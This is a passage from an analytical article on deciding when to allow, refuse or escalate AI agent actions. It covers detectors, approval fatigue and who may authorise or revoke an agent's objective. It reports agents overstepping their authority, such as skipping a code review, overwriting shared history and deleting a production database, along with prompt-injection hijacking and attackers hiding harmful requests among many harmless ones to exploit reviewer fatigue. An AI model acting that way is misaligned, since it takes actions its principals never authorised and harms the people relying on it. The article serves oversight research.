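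A common rule is to choose the option with the lowest *expected loss*, which is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's objective is unauthorised. In the failed release, $p$ is 0.14 after the agent selects unreviewed code. If the log may have lost a review, $p$ can still be 0.14 when the agent asks to route traffic.

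We use illustrative losses of 100 for wrongly allowing an irreversible action, 2 for wrongly allowing a reversible one, 5 for wrongly refusing a legitimate action, and 1 for asking, because it takes up someone's time. Correctly allowing or refusing an action has no loss, and we assume for now that the person asked always answers correctly.

| Decision | Irreversible action | At $p = 0.14$ | Reversible action | At $p = 0.14$ |
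|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $100p$ | 14 | $2p$ | 0.28 |
| Refuse | $5(1-p)$ | 4.3 | $5(1-p)$ | 4.3 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Routing traffic to unreviewed code is irreversible because nobody can undo what happens to users while they are on it. Selecting a version is easy to undo, so the gate should allow that but ask before routing traffic, even when the estimate is the same for both actions.

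With these losses, the gate should allow an irreversible action only if $p$ is below 0.01, refuse it if $p$ is above 0.8, and ask in between. It can allow a reversible action if $p$ is below 0.5. The decision can stay the same even when the estimate changes. An observer who starts with equal priors puts $p$ at 0.59 after the selection instead of 0.14, but the gate should ask about an irreversible action at either value.

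The estimate $p$ leaves out the harm that an agent with an authorised objective could do by mistake. If the contract clearly forbids an action, the gate should refuse it without calculating anything.

### How well detectors do

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, by Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), tests whether a detector works better when it has an explicit description of what the agent is for, called an *Intent Profile*. A language model extracts the profile from, in order of precedence, the organisation's policies, the responsibilities of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. The user's request is excluded because the detector has to judge it against the profile.

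The profile has five fields, which the agent that repairs releases could fill as follows.

| Field | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes and criteria for success | Keep production running on reviewed code |
| Function | Workflows and kinds of task | Deploy new versions and roll back failed ones |
| Tools | Permitted tools and the conditions on their use | Route traffic only after a review |
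| Data | Permitted sources and limits on their use | Code and logs, but no customer records |
| Boundaries | Prohibited behaviour, and when to refuse, redirect or escalate | Tell an engineer if a reviewer rejects the code |

Unlike a task contract, a profile stays the same from one task to the next, and a language model has to interpret it.

Copty and colleagues built their own benchmark for the first experiment. They fixed the correct label for each of 1,000 samples before GPT-5.4 wrote the text. Automatic checks and a second model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, then rejected 113 samples, leaving 887 covering 35 agents. Each sample is benign, out of scope (an innocent request outside the agent's job), abusive (a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent) or malicious (an explicit attack). A manual review of 100 samples found 98% of the labels correct.

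Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned the labels. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases found. Averaged over the four classes, F1 was 43% with no information about the agent, 45% with the raw policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile. For out-of-scope requests, the profile raised F1 from 8% to 76%, mainly because the model had labelled most of them benign without it.

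The improvement is large, but it may be smaller on real policies, which are longer and messier than the benchmark's short summaries. MAI-Thinking-1 approved the labels and then extracted the profiles, so both may reflect the same interpretation of an agent's scope.

The second experiment used AgentDojo, which other researchers built and which uses ordinary code to check whether an attack achieved its goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced 10,536 usable trajectories, of which 10,439 included an attack and only 97 did not. The attack achieved its goal in 2,480 trajectories, and the detectors had to separate these from all the others. The strongest competing detector was AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. Every detector also used GPT-4o.

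The main measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad runs caught against the share of good runs flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. We calculated the last column of the table from the other results.

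| Detector | AUROC | Precision at a threshold of 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | Good runs flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | about 9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | about 1% |
| Raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | about 13% |
| Trajectory alone | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | about 11% |

The profile-based detector ranks runs best, but AlignmentCheck makes far fewer false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based detector does better over most of the ROC curve, including where false alarms are rare, but an operator would need labelled runs to find the right threshold. AlignmentCheck normally outputs yes or no, and the researchers changed it to return a score, which may have lowered its AUROC. The comparison with the raw-configuration detector is better evidence for the profile, since those detectors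 differ mainly in the information they are given about the agent.

A third experiment used the profile to rewrite or block requests and outside content before the agent read them. In simulated responses on the 887 samples, the outcome was right 85% of the time on average across the four classes, compared with 78% for an existing filter and 69% with no protection. Using the profile worked no better than the filter on malicious requests, and success on benign requests fell from 97% to 91%.

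All the bad runs in AgentDojo involved an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has a little evidence on agents that overstep without an attacker. Auto mode lets a classifier approve or block a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier's first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. Auto mode also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so the agent can't persuade it to make a wrong decision.

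The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls that were harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

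### When most alarms are false

None of these results is yet a decision rule, because they don't show how likely an alarm is to be right in ordinary use. That depends on how often agents depart from their tasks. Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that are off task, $S$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $F$ the share of ordinary sessions that it flags. The precision, in the form that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to monitors of agents, is

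$$\frac{\pi S}{\pi S+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is off task, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are off task and the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. AlignmentCheck has similar detection and false alarm rates on AgentDojo, but 95.9% of its alarms there were correct because about a quarter of the runs were bad.

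Tests of other detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for each correct one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Precision also depends on which harmless runs are used in the test. In another measurement at 2%, the detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary runs but 3.9% against harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Most of the harmless runs in the Microsoft experiment were failed attacks, so its false alarm rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary work.

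A detector with 8% precision can still be useful for deciding when to ask. After an alarm, $p$ is 0.083, so the expected loss is 8.3 for allowing an irreversible action, 4.6 for refusing it and 1 for asking. Without an alarm, $p$ is about 0.0001 and the expected loss from allowing the action is 0.01. If each of the 100,000 sessions contains one irreversible action, the same illustrative losses add up as follows.

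| Policy | Questions asked | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 10,000 |
| Refuse after an alarm, otherwise allow | 0 | 5,995 |
| Ask after an alarm, otherwise allow | 1,089 | 2,089 |
| Ask every time | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Asking after an alarm is by far the best of these policies, although 92% of the questions concern harmless sessions. The detector's raw score can't replace $p$ in the calculation, because a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a session is bad only if about 90% of sessions with that score are bad. That share changes with the base rate.

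A threshold can also fail when conditions change. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) set thresholds on neutral episodes and tested them on episodes in which agents faced incentives or pressure. When GPT-6 Astra was the monitor, its warnings were almost always right, but it caught only 1% of the violations. Gemini 4 Argon caught 66% of the violations, and 81% of its warnings were right.

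False alarms also accumulate over a session. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call flagged 59% of the episodes in which the agent had done nothing wrong. If each alarm stops the agent, operators have to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate per session. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

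### Approval fatigue

The calculation so far assumes that the person asked always gives the right answer. But people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding tool. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

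Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result when it made auto mode the default. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that many testers weren't reading the prompts carefully.

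Better permission prompts may help. The study of cumulative violations, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half about unsafe requests, using one of four interfaces. The best interface shows the same facts as a chronological log does, but combines the relevant history into one statement of what the action would do, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

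| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Real reviewers also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they may become less careful.

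These error rates change the decision for the release. If a reviewer approves a share $m$ of unauthorised actions and refuses a share $r$ of legitimate ones, asking about an irreversible action costs

$$1+100pm+5(1-p)r.$$

At $p = 0.14$, the expected loss from asking is 9.1 with the short description and 5.0 with the best interface, compared with 4.3 for refusing outright. For Anthropic's testers it is at least 13.1, and about 14.3 after 50 prompts, which is slightly more than the expected loss from allowing the action without asking. The rates come from artificial tasks and the losses are illustrative, but asking is clearly a much weaker safeguard if the reviewer approves a quarter or more of the bad requests.

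Letting users set rules in advance is one way to reduce prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 people without a software background. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group reviewed each action. A second saw only the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

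Those who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18. But they blocked only 40% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Yan put all the later recruits in the group that wrote rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Even so, an "ask" rule leaves the decision to a person who may approve the action by default.

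Some users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among those 80, the prompts didn't make clear what a command would do.

If each request tires the reviewer, asking more often can make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gradually gets worse. When the gate sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions went ahead. At the best setting, the gate sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of dangerous actions went ahead. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the percentages are only illustrative. The simulation also shows how an attacker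 could exploit fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

Agent developers have largely accepted that approval fatigue is a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft favours referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. Users may also pay more attention if they are asked fewer, larger questions. Anthropic says that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although this may be partly because plans give users more to disagree with.

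Organisations can also measure fatigue directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices them. An organisation could then use its own value for $m$ to tell whether asking is better than refusing.

### If nobody can confirm the user's intent

The expected-loss rule needs a reliable $p$, but Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, doubt that anyone can check whether $p$ is reliable. They distinguish between whether an action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. A system can later check its prediction that a purchase would stay within budget, but it can never confirm what the user wanted, because that was a state of mind. Users can give feedback, but a good result may lead them to approve of something they never meant to authorise.

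The same problem affects thresholds. Developers might adjust a threshold until users stop complaining, but this measures what users tolerate, a problem Bhatia and Neuman call the calibration paradox. They recommend setting the threshold mainly by how reversible the action is, which agrees with the calculation for the release.

Bhatia and Neuman also want systems to report the rule check and the intent score separately, and to stop calling intent "verified". Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google for purchases by agents. It uses cryptography to enforce limits such as the amount and the merchant, but they worry that its name suggests it also proves that the user wanted the purchase. For a release with a possible gap in the log, the rule check might be reported as "review: cannot confirm" and the intent score as "estimated probability of an unauthorised objective: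 0.14". Separate reporting also prevents a reassuring score from hiding a broken rule.

The detector results are compatible with this argument. AgentDojo can label each run with certainty because its code checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money reached a certain account. The AUROC of 0.949 therefore measures how well a detector recognises an observable event. People often disagree when they have to judge behaviour. The annotators who rated agents' behaviour for *PreAct-Bench* had an average agreement of only 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

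Intent scores can still be useful, however. Noisy labels can show which of two detectors is better and which kinds of mistake it makes, as Anthropic's 52 cases did. An organisation can also avoid much of the problem by writing down what it authorises. A reviewer can then use a complete log to confirm whether production ran unreviewed code, even though nobody can confirm what an engineer had in mind when typing "fix the failed release". The written objective may still not match what the organisation wanted.

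Bhatia and Neuman also object to scores that pass from one company's agent to another's, because the receiving company doesn't have the conversation or the reasoning behind the score. It can trust the number blindly or try to work out its own, often without the information it needs. The sending company could share the evidence, but that might expose private data. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score without evidence is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it, and that a receiver that can't assess a score shouldn't act on it.

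The release supports their point, since two observers with different priors can get 0.14 and 0.59 from the same action. GPT-6 Astra's threshold failed under new conditions, which suggests that scores can lose their meaning even within one company. A rule such as "no routing before a review" is easier to pass from one company to another, as long as both agree on what counts as a review.

Finally, a correct refusal can leave the user worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a personal assistant reserves a flat by paying a deposit that the user will lose if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, which the user hasn't authorised. A monitor enforces the rules by stopping the process, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate or accept the demand.

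The table of losses leaves this out because it assigns zero loss to a correct refusal. Suppose stopping partway adds a loss of 20, whether or not the refusal is correct. At $p = 0.14$, refusing then has an expected loss of 24.3, compared with 14 for allowing an irreversible action. Refusing is therefore not always the cautious choice, and before allowing the first step, a gate may need to consider the loss from stopping partway. In the flat example, the gate could check which documents the agency requires before allowing the deposit payment.

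Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a remedy to each permission when it is granted, so that an agent at another company also has instructions for undoing the action. For example, permission to route traffic could include an instruction to restore the last reviewed release if something goes wrong. Some losses, such as a forfeited deposit, can't be reversed. Before causing one, the system should show the user what it has completed, what it can still undo and what is at stake, then let the user choose.

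Easy remedies might also make developers careless about checking intent. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want each reversal to count against the agent that caused it, though they acknowledge that nobody has measured whether developers do become careless.

The proposal to let the user choose depends on someone being available to answer. Anthropic's auto mode asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. When running without a user interface, it ends the process instead, which could leave a half-finished task in a bad state. For the release, the company could decide in advance that the agent should roll back if nobody answers within a set time.

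## Who decides that an objective is no longer authorised

An instruction such as "roll back if nobody answers" is an authorisation, so it counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. A decision that an agent must stop pursuing an objective must also come from someone entitled to make it. In the failed release, there are five candidates for that role: the engineer who typed the request, the company that runs the service, the developer of the model, an automated policy service, and an outside authority such as a regulator or court.

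### Five candidates and four powers

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties to an agent's action in a hierarchy, with the human user at the top, followed by the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. In a well-designed system, each party can pass on only the authority it received.

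This order treats the user as the source of legitimate authority. That suits a shopping assistant but not the release, where the engineer has only the authority the company granted. Surapani and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that an operator's policy may prohibit what a user requests. The hierarchy has no level for the developer or outside authorities, although either may be able to stop the agent.

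| Candidate | Knows best | Often doesn't know | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the request was meant to achieve | The organisation's rules and the agent's full record | Time, money or private data |
| Deploying organisation | Its own policies, systems and customers | What the user meant | Its service and its customers, and it may be liable |
| Developer | How the model fails in tests and across many customers | Local rules and the task at hand | Reputation and revenue |
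| Automated policy service | The rules and the record, at the moment of the action | Anything that nobody wrote into the rules | Nothing, since its operator bears the cost |
| Outside authority | The law and the interests of third parties | The details of the task, often until the harm is done | Little in any single case |

No candidate has all the relevant knowledge, so it makes sense to divide the decision into four powers. *Approving* an objective makes it authorised. *Narrowing* it removes some of the agent's options while the task continues. *Revoking* it ends the agent's authority to pursue it. *Ratifying* a departure means accepting something the agent has already done without approval.

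The powers can belong to different parties because mistakes in using them have different consequences. A wrong approval can let the agent do something nobody can undo, so few people should be able to approve. A wrong restriction often causes only a delay, so more people can safely be allowed to restrict. One reasonable allocation for the release follows.

| Power | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
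| Approve | The company, or someone it has appointed | The release manager permits the reviewed path and a rollback |
| Narrow | The company, the engineer, and the policy service within set limits | The engineer forbids a rollback because customers need the new version |
| Revoke | The company, or the engineer for the engineer's own request | The company cancels the repair |
| Ratify | Only someone who could have approved the departure beforehand | The company checks the unreviewed code and leaves it running |

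The developer can withdraw the model, and a regulator may be able to prohibit a whole type of use. Either would stop the repair without deciding whether the repair was a legitimate objective.

Ratification settles what happens to the code, but users were exposed to it before anyone reviewed it. Ratifying a shortcut also shouldn't change what the agent may do next time. If the company added each ratified shortcut to the task contract, it would gradually change the authorised objective to match the agent's departures from it. The monitor could go wrong in a similar way if it learned its priors from past repairs and counted the ratified shortcut as an ordinary attempt at A (production runs reviewed code).

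### Inference or declaration

Researchers disagree about whether a system may infer what a person has authorised or the person must declare it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue for declaration. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins available by April 2026, and sorted the defences that involve a user's intent into five types.

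| Defence | Papers | Products using it |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets boundaries, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| The user approves individual actions | 5 | 15 of 21 |
| The user writes a policy | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| The user labels data sources as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 of 21 |
| A model checks each action against the user's prompt | 5 | 0 of 21 |

Wang and colleagues call the last type *intent anchoring*. They object to it mainly because prompts leave out information that no model can recover. They cite an experiment on underspecified programming tasks in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often. The request "Fix the failed release" likewise leaves out the review.

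They also argue that text that misleads the agent may also mislead a model used to judge it. A declared rule such as "read only files in /project" avoids this problem because ordinary code can check it. By contrast, whether reading the system's password file is "relevant to fixing the web app" depends on assumptions the user never stated.

Finally, Wang and colleagues cite the fact that none of the 21 products uses intent anchoring as evidence that it is not reliable enough. This is their weakest argument. A company may leave out a feature because it is slow or expensive, and the survey relied on public documentation, which may not describe every safeguard. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's auto mode, whose classifier has to judge what the user consented to.

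Wang and colleagues also found problems with declarations. Most products that accept written policies take them in ordinary language and rely on the agent to follow them, which they consider no better than a promise to behave. In one research system, a model asked to write formal rules produced only about 71% of those needed. Boundaries also tend to widen, because users click "always allow" and rarely withdraw the permission. Only two of the 21 products, Cursor and OpenClaw, supported any way to narrow them. Wang and colleagues link such broad boundaries to an incident in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a development task.

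A declaration grants permission, whereas an inference is only evidence of what someone wants. The case for declaration therefore doesn't depend on people knowing or stating exactly what they want. For example, a signed payment order authorises the payment even if the signer was careless. Even a perfectly accurate inference that the engineer wants to skip the review would not authorise skipping it, because the engineer has no right to waive the review.

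Inference can still help people make declarations. Wang and colleagues suggest that models draft policies for users to edit, and they cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. A system that is wrong in about one case in seven is accurate enough to draft policies that someone will read, but not to set permissions that take effect automatically.

### Letting inference restrict authority but never extend it

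A possible compromise is to let an inferred objective remove permissions but never add them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) offers a way to state this precisely with its *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. Each action in the set must fit the task, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and fall within the institution's grant of authority. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

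In one example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if the change costs no more than $200. It must ask about an increase near that limit and get approval before changing an international itinerary. Because the company has approved this rule, the agent doesn't have to ask about every booking.

Let $D$ be the envelope and $J$ the set of actions that a monitor considers consistent with an authorised objective. The compromise permits only

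$$D' = D\cap J \subseteq D.$$

The agent gains no action that $D$ did not already contain, however wrong the monitor is about $J$. Armesto and Kolb prove more generally that making any of the four conditions stricter cannot add an action. The proof assumes that the set of possible actions stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a revision that gives the agent a new tool or role.

Inference can still extend authority in less obvious ways. If a model interprets "fix the failed release" as permission to skip the review, and the company adopts that interpretation as the contract without reading it, the inference has enlarged $D$ itself. Anthropic's results suggest this error is realistic, because most of the overstepping its classifier missed involved consent the user had never given.

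An estimate of the agent's objective can also extend the agent's authority if it is used to skip a request for approval. If the company requires a person to approve every routing of traffic, a reassuring score must not waive that approval. But if approval would be requested only because of a worrying score from the monitor, a better score can remove the request without giving the agent any new authority.

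Restrictions also cause losses when the inference is wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, allowing everything had an expected loss of 10,000. If the gate instead refuses after every alarm, the ten off-task sessions that the detector misses contribute a loss of 1,000, and the 999 false alarms add $999c$, where $c$ is the loss from wrongly refusing one action.

| Loss from one wrong refusal, $c$ | Total if the gate refuses after an alarm | Compared with allowing everything |
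|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,995 | better |
| 9 | 9,991 | about equal |
| 25 | 25,975 | much worse |

The restriction is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does less than about 9% as much harm as a wrong approval. That is plausible for an email, but less so for a repair during an outage.

A restriction can also prevent the agent from undoing harm. Suppose the agent has selected unreviewed code and routed traffic to it, and now asks to roll back. With $\beta = 2$, the monitor assigns a probability of 0.84 to B (production merely responds). Under the illustrative losses used earlier for reversible actions, the expected loss is 0.8 for refusing, 1 for asking and 1.68 for allowing. The gate would therefore refuse the rollback, even though it is the quickest way to get users off the unreviewed code. This happens because the calculation includes the agent's likely objective but not what the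 proposed action would do. The company should therefore list recovery actions that the gate cannot block because of the agent's estimated objective.

A blocked agent also cannot clear itself, because it adds no new actions to the record that could change the estimate. The monitor should therefore only be able to suspend the task, and someone with the authority to decide must then lift the suspension, keep part of it or revoke the objective by a set deadline. If nobody responds in time, the agent should carry out the recovery that the company approved in advance. Under this version of the compromise, an estimate can justify a temporary restriction, but approval, revocation and ratification still require a decision by a person or a rule that a person adopted.

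### Two legal tests for a changed purpose

Courts and regulators had to deal with changed purposes long before AI agents existed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations that collect personal data for one purpose and later want to use it for another. Article 5(1)(b) requires specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and prohibits later uses that are incompatible with them. If the new use doesn't rest on consent or on a law, Article 6(4) tells the organisation to consider, among other things:

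- any link between the old and new purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, such as whether it reveals someone's health;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption.

Suppose the agent reads customer records to find out which accounts the failed release has damaged. Warning those customers is closely linked to the repair, and they would probably expect it, whereas using the results to find customers who might buy a more expensive plan is less closely linked and may surprise them. The agent reads the same records in both cases, so the two uses differ only in purpose. The regulation doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a program can't calculate the answer from the text.

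The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) summarises American law on agents, who act on behalf of a principal. An agent has *actual authority* to take an action if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to take it. Actual authority covers the steps the principal specified and those necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them at the time.

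Under this test, a contractor who knows the company's review rule has no authority to skip the review. But if nobody mentioned the rule and nothing about the company suggested it, the contractor might have that authority, even though the company would have objected. The test therefore gives the principal a reason to communicate clearly the limits it sets.

The Restatement also lets a principal ratify an unauthorised act done on its behalf, which then counts as authorised from the start. The principal can ratify the act in words or by conduct that implies consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefits. But ratification doesn't bind a principal that was unaware of important facts, and a principal can't ratify only part of an act. For example, a company can't keep a sale that its agent made but reject the discount that the agent promised to secure the sale. These conditions would also be sensible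 for software agents. A company that sees "production responds" on a dashboard doesn't know enough to ratify a release that nobody reviewed.

| | GDPR compatibility | Actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the new purpose compatible with the old one? | Did the agent reasonably believe the principal wanted this? |
| Whose interests it protects | The people whose data the organisation uses | The principal, the agent and those who deal with them |
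| Who judges first | The organisation that wants the new use | The agent |
| Can it permit something nobody expressly approved? | Yes, a compatible use | Yes, an incidental step |

Neither test fits a software agent well. The GDPR applies only to personal data, and a repair may involve none. It also assumes that an organisation changes its purposes rarely enough to assess each change and inform the people affected, but an agent may revise its sub-goals many times an hour. The test protects the people in the records, so a new use can pass it even if the company didn't want that use.

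Agency law poses a more basic difficulty, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to hold a reasonable belief. An investigator can instead ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same messages, policies and tool results, and can answer that from the logs without knowing what the model believed.

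Both tests also let the party that wants the change judge it first, and both can extend authority based on that judgement. This is tolerable for people and companies because they may have to pay damages or a fine if they judge badly, whereas a software agent has no assets to pay with. A company can still give an agent similar latitude, but it should do so in writing and accept responsibility for the result.

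### Practice in late 2026

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft payment standard, is the most developed system for declaring authority. It builds a chain of digital signatures. A credential provider vouches for the user's identity for about a year, and the user's device then signs what the user authorises. In *immediate* mode, the user confirms the exact goods and price, and the agent only forwards the order. This authorisation lasts about 15 minutes. In *autonomous* mode, the user sets limits, such as a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the agent signs the final purchase itself. This authorisation lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.

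The chain can prove that a purchase stayed within signed limits on the amount, payee and merchant. Details such as the brand, colour and size are included only for information, so an agent could buy a racket in the wrong size and still pass. A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, also notes that the limits describe the transaction but not the state of the world when the agent acts. If a user authorises the purchase of a tent and the camping trip is then cancelled, the purchase can still satisfy every limit.

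Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), promises an audit trail that lets everyone resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but the specification does not cover dispute resolution. The signatures can show what the user authorised, but someone else must decide who pays for a disputed purchase. Fourez also says that merchants can assess whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation, which gives them a limited power to narrow the agent's authority. Mastercard's overview gives expiry times for each authorisation but describes no procedure for withdrawing one early.

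PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, will review and develop both Verifiable Intent and Google's related payments protocol. This may give the group control over which limits users can declare.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by asking how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, how to handle authority delegated by a user, and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools. It also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. The paper focuses on agents that companies run internally, with software deployment as one possible test case, and excludes agents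 from untrusted outside sources.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned against giving agents their users' credentials, because no one can then tell from the logs whether the user or the agent acted. In the case of the release, the company couldn't tell whether the engineer had waived the review or the agent had skipped it.

NIST followed this on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should also stay separate from what it decides to try, which agrees with the rule that an agent's own plan can't extend its authority.

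The principles are a starting point, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. In mid-November, NCCoE's page for the NIST project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide, which could show companies how to revoke an agent's access. Companies would still have to decide which staff may revoke it.

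A developer can sometimes decide alone when to suspend and resume a model's use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use, in ways that its existing evaluations had not covered. It paused access, then added new evaluations, monitoring of whole sequences of actions and more control for users before restoring limited access. OpenAI was the developer, the deploying organisation and the users' employer, so it could revoke and restore access without resolving a conflict between those roles.

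It made a broader decision in September. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both decisions concerned a whole model rather than the objective of a particular task. A developer is well placed to make them because it sees failures that no single customer would notice. But if it withdraws a model that customers already use, it may interrupt thousands of legitimate tasks, and it cannot know which are safe to stop halfway.

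### When the parties disagree

The simplest way to combine the limits of several principals is to allow only what all of them permit. If the engineer forbids a rollback in the release, the agent can use only the reviewed path. If no reviewer is available either, the agent can select the code but can't finish the repair. This is safe but leaves production down, so someone has to make the final decision.

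Here the company should decide, because the engineer's authority came from it. The Intent Profile described earlier similarly ranks the organisation's policies above the agent's role and the developer's configuration. This order shouldn't apply everywhere, because the party that can lift a restriction should be the one whose money, data or systems it protects. If a shopper sets a spending limit, for example, the company that operates the shopping agent has no right to raise it, because the money is the shopper's.

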